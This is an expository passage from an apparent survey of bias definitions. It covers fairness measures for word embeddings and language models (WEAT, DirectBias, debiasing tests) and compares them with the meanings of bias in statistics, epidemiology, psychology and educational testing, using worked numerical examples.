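| Difference in the data | Difference in the model | BiasAmp in *BRIDGE the Gap* | Soetan's category |
|---|---|---|---|
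| 10 points | 20 points | +10, amplification | reflection of the data |
| 10 points | 5 points | −5, attenuation | reflection of the data |
| 10 points | −5 points | −15, reversal | amplification |

A model that doubles every difference in its data would have an amplification rate of zero by Soetan's method. Because the ≁ in the formula for overamplification has no direction, all three rows could satisfy the formula, but only the top row is an exaggeration. "Reversal" would be a better name for what the audit found. If an evaluator reports both differences and not only a label, readers can see which of these happened.

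Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings, or 65.6%, were contradictions of this kind, and concludes that the model generated most of its bias rather than inheriting it from the data. The evidence for this is weak. The paper's tables list only 17 significant findings, and some of the contradictions depend on tiny differences, such as 5.38 against 5.17 uses of "agreed" per 10,000 words. The published rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76, which suggests that they come from only about 2,100 words. "Requested" never occurs in those notes, but at the rate for white patients it would occur only about once, so its absence is little evidence of a difference.

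The audit also compares unlike texts, as the first comparison for Stable Diffusion did. It compares a word's frequency in all notes about a group with its probability at one position in a sentence, after a phrase like "black male patient" that doctors may seldom write. Soetan acknowledges both problems. In addition, ClinicalBERT is BERT, a general language model, further trained on hospital notes. Where its predictions contradict those notes, the association may come from BERT's original training texts.

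## How this compares with bias in word embeddings

Shah and colleagues give formulas for selection bias, label bias and overamplification, but they describe semantic bias only in words. Other researchers had been using formulas to measure bias in embeddings since 2016. Those formulas have no terms for people, predictions or a stated ideal, so their results don't translate directly into measurements of predictive bias.

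### The gender direction

One can picture a word's embedding as an arrow from a shared starting point. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar arrows. The differences between arrows also carry meaning, so subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king".

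In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues showed that this arithmetic also reproduces stereotypes. In a popular embedding learned from Google News articles, "man" minus "woman" was close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They generated 150 word pairs that the embedding related in the same way as "she" and "he", and showed each pair to ten crowdworkers. For 29 pairs, including "nurse" and "surgeon", at least half the workers called the pair stereotyped.

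Their measure of bias takes three steps:

1. Subtract the arrows in ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father".
2. Find the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. This is the gender direction, g.
3. Calculate the cosine between g and each word that ought to be neutral, ignore the sign, and average the results.

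As a formula, this is:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

N is the set of neutral words. It excludes words like "brother" because gender is part of their meaning. The parameter c controls how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the measure is a plain average, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations.

Two gender-neutral words can also be similar because of gender, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attribute 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction.

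### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. If people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists infer that they associate flowers more closely with pleasantness. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosines between word vectors instead of reaction times.

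WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. ("Attribute" here refers to words, not to a characteristic of a person.) Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

s(w) = mean cosine with the words in A − mean cosine with the words in B

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, divided by the spread of all the scores:

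d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

With invented similarities, where A contains male words and B female ones, the calculation looks like this:

| Target word | Set | Mean cosine, male words | Mean cosine, female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| pilot | X | 0.28 | 0.22 | +0.06 |
| nurse | Y | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
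| librarian | Y | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.04 |

The mean score is +0.08 for X and −0.08 for Y, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation is 0.086, so d is 0.16 / 0.086, or about 1.86 out of a maximum of 2. If every score were a tenth as large, the difference and the standard deviation would be too, and d would still be 1.86. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the associations are.

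To test for significance, the researcher reshuffles the target words into sets of the same size and counts how often the difference is larger than the original. Two sets of two words allow only six such divisions, too few to establish significance, while two sets of eight allow 12,870. A significant result means that a random division of these words would seldom produce as large a difference. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out, the "subjects" of the test are words, not people.

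They applied WEAT to an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text and found every human bias they looked for, including these:

| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

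They caution against comparing the last two columns directly, since one describes variation between people and the other variation between words.

### The ideal that both measures assume

Direct bias and WEAT both use a score of zero to mean no bias, but they assume different ideals. Direct bias is zero only if every neutral word is at right angles to the gender direction, while WEAT is zero if the two target sets have the same average association. If all four occupations in the example had a score of +0.08, every occupation would lean towards men and direct bias would be above zero, but WEAT would still be zero because the two sets would have the same average.

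The formula for bias in word embeddings sets the same ideal in advance whether the embedding is used in a search engine or a history of journalism, whereas the ideal for predictive bias depends on the application.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues didn't present a WEAT score of zero as a goal. They use "bias" for any prior information and "prejudice" for the harmful kind, which they think nobody can identify from the numbers alone. Their results support this. The score for flowers and insects is higher than the score for names, but only the association with names needs correcting. Zero became an ideal when other researchers began using WEAT to measure how well they had removed bias.

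### Words in contexts as the population

The distributions in predictive bias describe people, such as the share of writers under 35 or the error rate for each dialect. A word embedding represents words, so it has a vector for "nurse" but not for any particular nurse. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that embeddings have "no clear individuals" and no predefined classification task.

This is why Shah and colleagues treat semantic bias as a special case, in which the population can be words in contexts. The training texts mention gendered pronouns alongside occupations in non-ideal proportions, which can happen even if women wrote half of the texts. Shah and colleagues place semantic bias in the embedding model's parameters and hold that it affects both disparities indirectly, by creating other biases such as overamplification. Another reason they list it separately is that developers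 often download a finished embedding without access to its training texts, so they can't check those texts for other faults.

A mismatch formula that compares an ideal with counts of how often each gender accompanies each occupation can misrepresent the bias in a word embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. By this count, "nurse" would be a male word, although its vector is closer to "female". Cosines between vectors can't replace the counts, because they aren't probabilities and don't add up to 1.

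### A score that comes close to a formula

Language models that predict hidden words do provide probabilities. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used them to measure bias in BERT, which gives a word a different embedding in each sentence. Their procedure for "programmer" is:

1. Give the model "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the blank.
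2. Hide the occupation too, so that the model sees "___ is a ___", and record the probability of "he" in the first blank.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result from the result for "he".

Suppose the probabilities are 60% for "he" and 10% for "she" with the occupation visible, and 40% and 20% with it hidden. The score for "he" is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, and the score for "she" is log(0.1 / 0.2), or −0.69. The difference is 1.10.

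Shah and colleagues call their definition of outcome disparity analogous to this score, though they don't spell out the two distributions. The score implies these:

- Actual: Q(pronoun | occupation), the model's probabilities when it sees the occupation.
- Ideal: P(pronoun | occupation) = Q(pronoun), the model's probabilities when the occupation is hidden.

For the two pronouns alone, the actual distribution in the example is 86% "he" and 14% "she", and the ideal is 67% and 33%. The KL divergence between them is 0.094 nats. A positive score means that the occupation raises the probability of "he" relative to that of "she". The log-likelihood ratio that Shah and colleagues propose has the opposite sign because it subtracts the actual distribution from the ideal.

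This ideal is questionable because it comes from the model under test. A model that assigns "he" twice the probability of "she" for every occupation would score zero for all of them. Under an ideal of equal shares, the gap would be log 2, or 0.69, for each occupation.

Kurita and colleagues' results also suggest that the baseline matters. Among the job titles of 1,000 highly paid county employees, 88.5% were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she", but so were 80.0% of the positive character traits on one list and 78.9% of the negative traits on another. Since positive and negative traits skewed towards "he" at almost the same rate, part of the skew may come from the sentence with two blanks rather than from the jobs or traits.

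### A century of census data

Embeddings can also be evidence about the society that produced the texts. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) measured how much closer each occupation's word was to words for women than to words for men, and compared this with the share of women in the occupation. They report r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

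| Comparison | r² |
|---|---|
| Google News embedding, women's share of occupations in 2015 | 0.499 |
| Nine embeddings, one per decade from 1910 to 1990, women's share in the same decade | at least 0.123 |
| All nine decades together, with one line for all | 0.236 |
| All nine decades together, with an adjustment for each decade | 0.298 |
| Google News embedding, Hispanic share of occupations in 2010 | 0.279 |
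| Google News embedding, Asian share of occupations in 2010 | 0.065 |

Adjusting for each decade adds little, so a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade. The average association also moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered these occupations.

The evidence is better for these averages than for individual jobs, because an r² of 0.123 leaves almost 88% of the variation between occupations unexplained. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found a much higher correlation of 0.90 (an r² of 0.81), but they used a different embedding and measure, and only 50 occupations with one-word names. The historical embeddings were also biased towards men. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men.

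James Zou, who worked on both this study and the one by Bolukbasi and colleagues, told Stanford News (2018) that researchers could use stereotypes in embeddings as a "historical lens" instead of removing them. Others have since used embeddings to study stereotypes on a larger scale. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, for example, applies WEAT to Wikipedia texts in 82 languages to compare stereotypes between countries.

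Shah and colleagues describe this as a difference between being descriptively correct and normatively wrong. In their terms, the ideal depends on how the embedding is used. A historian who wants to know how Americans thought of nurses in the 1950s needs an embedding that reproduces the association between nurses and women, so removing it would introduce an error. An employer ranking applicants for a nursing job needs an embedding in which that association has no influence, because even an accurate figure for women's share of nurses is no evidence about whether a particular man is a good nurse.

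A model's associations can also be both false and objectionable. Shah and colleagues discuss sentiment systems that assign more negative emotion to a sentence when its subject has a typically Black name. They think this probably reflects and exaggerates a stereotype of this kind.

### Removing the direction but not the association

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a way to debias an embedding in two steps. The first, neutralising, subtracts from each neutral word the part of its arrow that lies along the gender direction. The second, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. Equalising can remove useful distinctions, since "to grandfather a regulation" has a meaning that "to grandmother" lacks, so they also offer a softer version that changes the embedding less.

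Neutralising makes direct bias zero by construction, so a score of zero isn't evidence that the method worked. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for remaining gender associations in embeddings debiased with this method and with GN-GloVe, which tries to confine gender to one number per word during training. They took words with strong gender associations in the original embedding, excluding those that are gendered by definition, and checked whether they could still tell from the debiased embeddings which gender each word had leaned towards.

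| Test | Neutralising and equalising, before and after | GN-GloVe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters by similarity | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Training a classifier on 1,000 words and testing it on 4,000 others | 98.3%, 88.9% | 98.7%, 96.5% |

The figures are the percentage of words matched to the right gender, where guessing would give 50%. Gonen and Goldberg explain that debiasing leaves most similarities between words almost unchanged. For example, suppose two occupations have a cosine of 0.400 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction, which is the average for occupations. Removing that direction lowers their similarity only to about 0.396. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so a program that sorts CVs could still learn to treat such words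 alike.

Some of what remained is legitimate, because the words with the strongest female associations included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would belong together even without prejudice. But the pattern also held for professions. After neutralising and equalising, the correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-leaning words near it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the gender information survives, but they didn't test whether any application uses it.

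### From embeddings to applications

In a simple enough system, a biased association in the embedding directly affects the predictions. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a sentiment program that scores each word by its closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words, then adds up the scores. Because European American names are closer to pleasant words in the embedding, replacing one with an African American name lowers the sentence's score. Most classifiers are less transparent. Training on labelled examples determines how much weight they give each part of an embedding, which may remove or amplify the effect of a biased association.

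Kurita and colleagues tested this with a system that uses BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns. About 10% of each referred to neither of the two people named in the passage, but the system gave this outcome an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. The probability for female pronouns tended to be higher in passages on topics that BERT associated with men. Kurita and colleagues call this correlation high, but it was only 0.207. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to predict much about any given passage.

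Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They built hundreds of models on these embeddings and compared each embedding's WEAT score with the gaps in the models' precision and recall between groups. These gaps measure error disparity between the people mentioned in the texts, not between the writers.

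| Application | Relationship between WEAT and the gaps |
|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns, English | moderate and positive with the word2vec algorithm, none with fastText |
| Detecting hate speech by its target's gender, English | none overall; for recall, positive with one way of changing the embedding and negative with the other |
| Detecting hate speech against women, Spanish | none, or negative |
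| Detecting hate speech against migrants, Spanish | none overall; positive or negative in a few conditions |

Embeddings can still matter a great deal, even though WEAT is a poor guide to their effect. Before any changes, English hate speech models with fastText embeddings had a precision 10 points higher for attacks on men than for attacks on women. With word2vec embeddings, precision was 4 points lower for attacks on men, so the choice of embedding reversed the disparity.

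Part of the reason may be that WEAT and the applications used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. This gave a moderate to high correlation for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation depends on the data. In an earlier experiment, a measure of bias in a language model's representations correlated strongly with bias in its use, but the researchers had calculated both on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* calculated the first measure on another dataset, r² was only 0.025.

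An embedding score therefore seems to predict disparities best when the evaluator calculates it from the application's own data. But an evaluator who has that data can usually measure the disparity directly. The 2024 study, which has the most favourable results, still advises against replacing the pronoun test with WEAT, because WEAT could underestimate the bias.

Psychologists face a similar problem with the Implicit Association Test, which inspired WEAT. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's scores on the test didn't predict how cooperatively they behaved.

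### Short tests of language models

Many tests of newer models compare the probabilities of words or sentences. *AmchiBias* (2026) measures stereotypes about identity groups in Goa, India, with pairs of sentences in English and Konkani. The score is the percentage of pairs for which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, and 50% indicates no consistent preference. The ideal is still no difference, as it was in WEAT ten years earlier.

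A model that is very poor at Konkani would also score about 50%, because it would choose almost at random. *AmchiBias* therefore also tests whether the model chooses meaningful sentences over meaningless ones. A score near 50% on both tests is evidence that the model is poor at Konkani, so its bias score doesn't show that it is fair.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether short tests predict what a model writes in realistic use. They gave three short tests to seven models trained to follow instructions. One test presents an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words as the next word. The models also wrote three kinds of longer text about people in the same 40 occupations: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people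 learning English.

The least biased model on a short test was also the least biased in realistic writing only as often as chance would predict. Results for the three kinds of writing were also largely unrelated to each other, so a realistic test of bedtime stories can't replace a test of user profiles. With only seven models, a correlation must be at least about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Its results are still good evidence against choosing a model by its score on a short test.

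Lum and colleagues also question the usual division between tests of a model's internal representations and tests of its performance on a task. The question-answering benchmark BBQ counts as a task, but few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. Conversely, a model that completes "accountant is" many times will produce male and female words in proportion to their probabilities. A score based on those probabilities therefore describes real output, if anyone uses the model that way.

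### What an embedding score can stand in for

To find predictive bias, an evaluator needs several things that embedding scores don't supply:

| The definition requires | An embedding score has |
|---|---|
| a target population of people | lists of words that a researcher chose |
| predictions, and correct labels for measuring error | similarities or word probabilities |
| an ideal for the application, in the case of outcome disparity | no difference, or the model's own baseline, whatever the application |

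A high bias score for an embedding is a reason to test systems that use it for bias on the same attribute. For example, if an embedding places African American names closer to unpleasant words, the developer of a sentiment classifier should test the classifier on sentences that differ only in the name. This test is still needed when the score is low, because debiasing can lower the score while leaving the associations available to the classifier.

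To test whether semantic bias is the origin of a disparity, an evaluator can replace the embedding, keep the labelled texts and training method fixed, and measure the disparity again. Several training runs with each embedding would show whether the change is larger than the usual variation between runs. If the disparity reliably shrinks, the old embedding was contributing to it, even if both embeddings have the same WEAT score.

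An embedding score can replace a measurement of outcome disparity only when the application uses the scored quantity as its output. If a writing tool fills in the pronoun after "The engineer said that", the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" determine what users see. The evaluator still has to choose the ideal distribution and weight the sentences by how often users write them. If the tool always inserts the more probable pronoun, the inserted pronouns will be more lopsided than the probabilities, so the evaluator has to measure the pronouns the tool inserts.

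## How this differs from bias in statistics and social science

Statisticians and social scientists used the word "bias" long before NLP researchers did, and they mostly mean something else by it. Some of their formulas look much like those for predictive bias, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one kind of bias for a claim about another.

### Bias in an estimator

An estimator is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from a sample, such as using the average income of 500 people as an estimate for a whole country. Its bias is its expected value minus the true value:

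Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

Here θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate, and E is the average over all the samples the researcher could have drawn. Like predictive bias, statistical bias is a gap between an actual and a desired value. But the desired value is the true value, so nobody has to choose an ideal. The formula also doesn't involve groups of people.

Estimator bias also affects measurements of predictive bias. Estimates of the KL divergence tend to be too large in small samples, even when the model has no outcome disparity.

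In statistics, calling an estimator biased is not in itself a criticism, because statisticians often accept some bias to make their estimates less variable. An estimator's mean squared error, which is its average squared distance from the truth, equals its variance plus the square of its bias. An unbiased estimator with a variance of 9 therefore has a mean squared error of 9, while an estimator with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has a mean squared error of 5 and is usually the better choice.

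### Samples that depend on the outcome

Sample selection bias is an error in an estimated relationship that arises because people's chance of entering the sample depends on the outcome under study. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, give an example from American experiments of the 1970s with income supplements, which included only families below a certain income. Some researchers later used the data to study other questions. Suppose one of them wanted to know how schooling affects income, and the sample contained only people who earned less than $15,000. With invented incomes in thousands of dollars, the data might look like this:

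| Schooling | Incomes in the population | Incomes in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6, 8, 10 | 6, 8, 10 |
| Medium | 10, 12, 14 | 10, 12, 14 |
| High | 14, 16, 18 | 14 |

In the population, average income rises by $4,000 with each level of schooling. A straight line fitted to the sample rises by only $3,250 per level, because the one highly educated person in the sample earns unusually little.

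Shah and colleagues' formula for selection bias, Q(Aₛ) ≁ P(Aₜ), would also show a mismatch here, since highly educated people make up a third of the population but a seventh of the sample. But correcting this mismatch makes the estimate worse. If the researcher reweights the sample so that each level of schooling counts equally, the slope falls to $3,000, because the weights restore the right share of highly educated people but not the missing high earners among them.

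If the sample instead leaves out all highly educated people but includes everyone else, the mismatch in schooling is larger, but the slope is exactly $4,000. Winship and Mare explain that choosing people only by a measured predictor, such as schooling, leaves the estimate unbiased if the predictor has the same effect throughout its range.

Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated the problem as one of a missing variable. For people in the sample, average income given schooling is:

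E[Y | X, in sample] = Xβ + E[u | X, in sample]

X is schooling with a constant term, β contains the coefficients the researcher wants, and u is the part of income that schooling doesn't explain. In the population, u averages zero at every level of schooling. In the sample, it averages −$2,000 among people with high schooling, and an ordinary regression leaves this average out. Heckman's method estimates each person's probability of entering the sample, uses it to estimate the missing average, and adds that estimate to the regression as a term. Winship and Mare call this the most widely used approach, but warn that its results can be sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people entered the sample.

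Berk (1983), in *Introduction to Sample Selection Bias in Sociological Data*, complained that sociologists had largely ignored such work, although selection threatens both internal and external validity. A study has internal validity if its conclusions are right for the people it studied, and external validity if they also apply to others. Shah and colleagues cite Berk as background for their category of selection bias, but their formula mainly concerns external validity, because it compares the people behind the training data with the people the model will be used on.

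### Associations that are not effects

Epidemiologists often want to know whether an exposure causes a disease. They can calculate a risk ratio, which is the share of exposed people who have the disease divided by the share of unexposed people who have it. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) say in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that bias is present when this ratio differs from the causal risk ratio, which is the share of people who would have the disease if everyone were exposed divided by the share who would have it if nobody were.

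One of their examples involves a genetic variant and smoking, both of which cause heart disease. Neither affects the other, so the causal risk ratio between them is 1. With invented numbers:

| | People | People with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Variant, smoker | 100 | 60 |
| Variant, non-smoker | 100 | 40 |
| No variant, smoker | 100 | 40 |
| No variant, non-smoker | 100 | 10 |

In the whole population, half the people smoke whether or not they have the variant, so the risk ratio is 1. Among heart patients, 60% of those with the variant smoke, compared with 80% of those without it (40 out of 50), so the ratio is 0.75. The ratio is lower among patients because those who lack the variant are more likely to have become ill for another reason, and smoking is one of the main ones. A researcher who studied only patients might wrongly conclude that the variant discourages smoking.

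The variant and smoking both cause heart disease, so studying only patients means conditioning on a common effect. Hernán and colleagues propose using the term "selection bias" for every bias with this structure. It includes Berkson's bias, in which two unrelated diseases appear related among hospital patients because each can lead to admission. Even a randomised trial can have selection bias if treatment and poor health both make people more likely to drop out.

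Hernán and colleagues distinguish selection bias from confounding, in which the exposure and the outcome have a common cause. The Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017) notes that not all authors separate the two so strictly. An older definition of selection bias covers any case where the association among the people in a study differs from the association among all eligible people. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) argues that this definition gives little or no guidance on how to find and control the bias.

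### Errors of human judgement

In psychology, a bias is usually a systematic error in how people think. Shah and colleagues trace this meaning to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in the 1970s that human judgement departs from the rules of probability in predictable ways. The usual explanation is that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that are often useful but sometimes misleading. Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper was about availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, more English words have K as their third letter than as their first, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

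This bias is measured against the correct answer and doesn't require any difference between groups, since people of all ages can make the same mistake about K. It can become label bias, a source of predictive bias, when it leads annotators to misjudge one group's posts.

Shah and colleagues also relate one model of human judgement to overamplification. The resemblance is loose, because overamplification is a departure from the training data, which may themselves be wrong. Shah and colleagues add that most research on decision-making assumes unbiased data, although its participants have mostly been students at Western universities. Findings about judgement bias can therefore be affected by selection bias.

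### Estimating effects and predicting cases

Shah and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the fields to their aims. Quantitative social scientists mostly estimate parameters to test hypotheses, such as whether schooling raises income. NLP researchers mostly want to predict cases that the model hasn't seen, and a wrong coefficient matters to them only if it makes the predictions worse. A study can therefore be biased for estimating parameters but not for predicting new cases, or the reverse.

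Hernán and colleagues give the example of people who carry matches, who have a higher risk of lung cancer because many of them smoke, although the matches have no effect on the disease. Suppose that 7% of people who carry matches get lung cancer, compared with 1.5% of other people, and that these rates and the share of people who carry matches are the same for men and women. A model that predicts risk from matches alone is right on average for both sexes and makes equally large errors for both. If the true rates are the ideal, the model has no predictive bias with respect to gender. But the risk ratio is about 4.7, while the causal risk ratio is 1. The model could help a hospital choose whom to screen, but it could not correctly predict how banning matches would affect cancer rates.

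Conversely, an estimate from a randomised trial can lead to an error disparity without any causal bias. Suppose everyone would score 50 on a reading test without a certain course. The course adds 10 points for people under 40, who make up 80% of the population, and 30 points for everyone else. A trial with a random sample of this population gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, which is 14 points. A college that uses this estimate predicts a score of 64 for everyone who takes the course, which is 4 points too high for younger people and 16 points too low for older people.

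### What each testing definition holds fixed

Educational testing shares NLP's aim of prediction, since admissions tests exist to predict how students will do, but its researchers have defined bias in different ways. In *Test Bias* (1966; journal version 1968), Cleary called a test biased for members of a subgroup if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them. To check for this, one fits a single equation that predicts everyone's grades from their test scores, then sees whether the predictions for the subgroup are consistently too high or too low.

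This is nearly the mirror image of the definition that Shah and colleagues took from Swinton:

| Definition | What it holds fixed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Swinton | the true outcome | the predictions for each group |
| Cleary | the prediction | the true outcomes in each group |
| Outcome disparity | neither | each group's predictions with the ideal for that group |

Suppose three models predict whether students will pass a course. There are 100 students in each group, and 50 pass in group 1 and 35 in group 2. The models make the same predictions for group 1 but not for group 2:

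| | Passed, predicted to pass | Passed, predicted to fail | Failed, predicted to pass | Failed, predicted to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, all models | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group 2, model K | 28 | 7 | 13 | 52 |
| Group 2, model L | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Group 2, model M | 25 | 10 | 10 | 55 |

Model K is unbiased by Swinton's definition because, in both groups, it predicts a pass for 80% of the students who pass and 20% of those who fail. But 68% of its predicted passes in group 2 are correct, compared with 80% in group 1, so it is biased by Cleary's definition. It also predicts 41 passes in group 2 when 35 students pass, which is an outcome disparity if the true pass rates are the ideal.

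Model L is unbiased by Cleary's definition because, in both groups, 80% of the students predicted to pass do pass, as do 20% of those predicted to fail. But it predicts only 25 passes in group 2, and it identifies only 57% of the students in that group who pass, compared with 80% in group 1.

Model M has no predictive bias by Shah and colleagues' definition. It has no outcome disparity, because it predicts exactly 35 passes in group 2, and no error disparity, because it makes 20 mistakes in each group. It is biased by both older definitions, but in opposite directions. Of the students it predicts will pass, 71% in group 2 do, compared with 80% in group 1, so by Cleary's definition it is biased in favour of group 2. Of the students who do pass, it predicts a pass for only 71% in group 2, compared with 80% in group 1, so by Swinton's definition it is biased against group 2.

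Outcome disparity is therefore not strictly a generalisation of Swinton's definition, because it does not include that definition as a special case. The two come close when the groups have the same true outcomes. A model that treats people with equal outcomes alike must then give each group the same distribution of predictions. When the true outcomes differ, as they do here, a model can satisfy either definition and violate the other.

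*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history of the field, describes a closer predecessor. In 1973, Marshall Jones called a test "mean fair" to a group if the group's average predicted score equals its average actual score. Outcome disparity extends this comparison from averages to whole distributions, and the ideal distribution doesn't have to be the actual results.

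Cleary's condition also implies Jones's as long as the predictions remain scores. If model L gave probabilities of 80% and 20% instead of predicting "pass" and "fail", its average prediction for group 2 would be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%, which is the true rate. Its outcome disparity comes from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions.

An evaluator who wants a result comparable with Swinton's should compare predictions among people with the same true outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, this means reporting the false positive and false negative rates for each group.

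### Black students' grades in two studies

Cleary tested the SAT for bias at three racially integrated colleges. At the two in the eastern United States, the equations for predicting Black and white students' grades did not differ significantly. At the third, in the south-west, they differed significantly, and the common equation predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Cleary concluded that the test was slightly biased in their favour at that college.

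Finding enough Black students was difficult because some colleges had too few for the analysis and most kept no record of race. At two colleges, Cleary had judges identify Black students from photographs in their files. Cleary also cautioned that results from three colleges could not support general conclusions.

In *The Graduate Management Admission Test Prediction Bias Study*, published by the Educational Testing Service, Braun and Jones (1981) found a similar pattern at American business schools. They predicted students' first-year averages from their undergraduate grades and their scores on the GMAT, the admission test for these schools. A single equation for Black and white students tended to overestimate Black students' averages.

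Braun and Jones then built a system that took ethnic status into account, and its predictions were substantially better. This was difficult because members of a subgroup may be thinly spread across many schools, as they explain in *Unbiased Predictions in Sparse Data Problems GMAT* (1982). They used empirical Bayes methods, which typically pull the uncertain estimate for each school towards the pattern across all schools. This introduces some bias into the estimates for individual schools in exchange for better predictions for groups.

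Later work has mostly found overprediction for Black students too, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Aguinis and Culpepper describe a 2010 simulation by Aguinis and others that suggested the standard regression procedure is biased. It tends to miss differences between groups in how steeply grades rise with test scores, and to find overprediction for minority groups even when there may be none. In 2013, researchers at the College Board, which owns the SAT, still found consistent overprediction for Black students in data from 177 institutions.

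Mbekeani and Koretz point out in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* that such studies mix the effects of race with those of high schools. The overprediction may arise partly because Black and Hispanic students attend schools whose graduates, whatever their race, do worse in college than their scores predict.

Overprediction doesn't show whether a test treats Black students well by Swinton's definition. Model M also overpredicts for group 2 in Cleary's sense, but among students who will pass, those in group 2 are less likely to get a favourable prediction than those in group 1. Selection adds to the uncertainty, because these studies can only use the grades of students who enrolled. Winship and Mare describe research in which SAT scores predicted graduation only weakly within colleges, but strongly once the researchers accounted for who applied, who got in and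 who attended.

### Why testing researchers did not agree

Hutchinson and Mitchell trace interest in test bias to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led Americans to ask whether tests for jobs and colleges discriminated illegally. Between 1966 and 1976, researchers proposed more than a dozen definitions of fairness, several of them identical to ones that computer scientists reinvented in the 2010s. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the topic in 1976, but work on quantitative definitions then seems to have stopped.

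One obstacle was mathematical. In 1971, Richard Darlington expressed four definitions as limits on how closely a test score may correlate with group membership. Suppose the correlation between group and true outcome is 0.2, and the correlation between test score and true outcome is 0.5. The four definitions then require these correlations between group and test score:

| Definition | Required correlation |
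|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Robert Thorndike's, which compares each group's selection rate with its success rate | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score among people with the same true outcome, as Swinton's definition would require | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| No link between group and score at all | 0 |

The top three definitions in the table agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are unrelated. Later impossibility results about error rates have similar exceptions. Darlington noted that Thorndike's definition lies between those above and below it in the table, but warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

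The other obstacle was that each definition contains a value judgement. Cleary's suits someone who wants equally accurate predictions for every group, while Thorndike's suits someone who wants each group to get places in proportion to its successes. Statistics can't determine which of these matters more. By 1976, researchers such as Robert Linn were urging their colleagues to address these values explicitly, and others proposed weighing the social benefits of each decision instead. Hutchinson and Mitchell also think interest died out because the research became less tied to practical social, political and legal needs.

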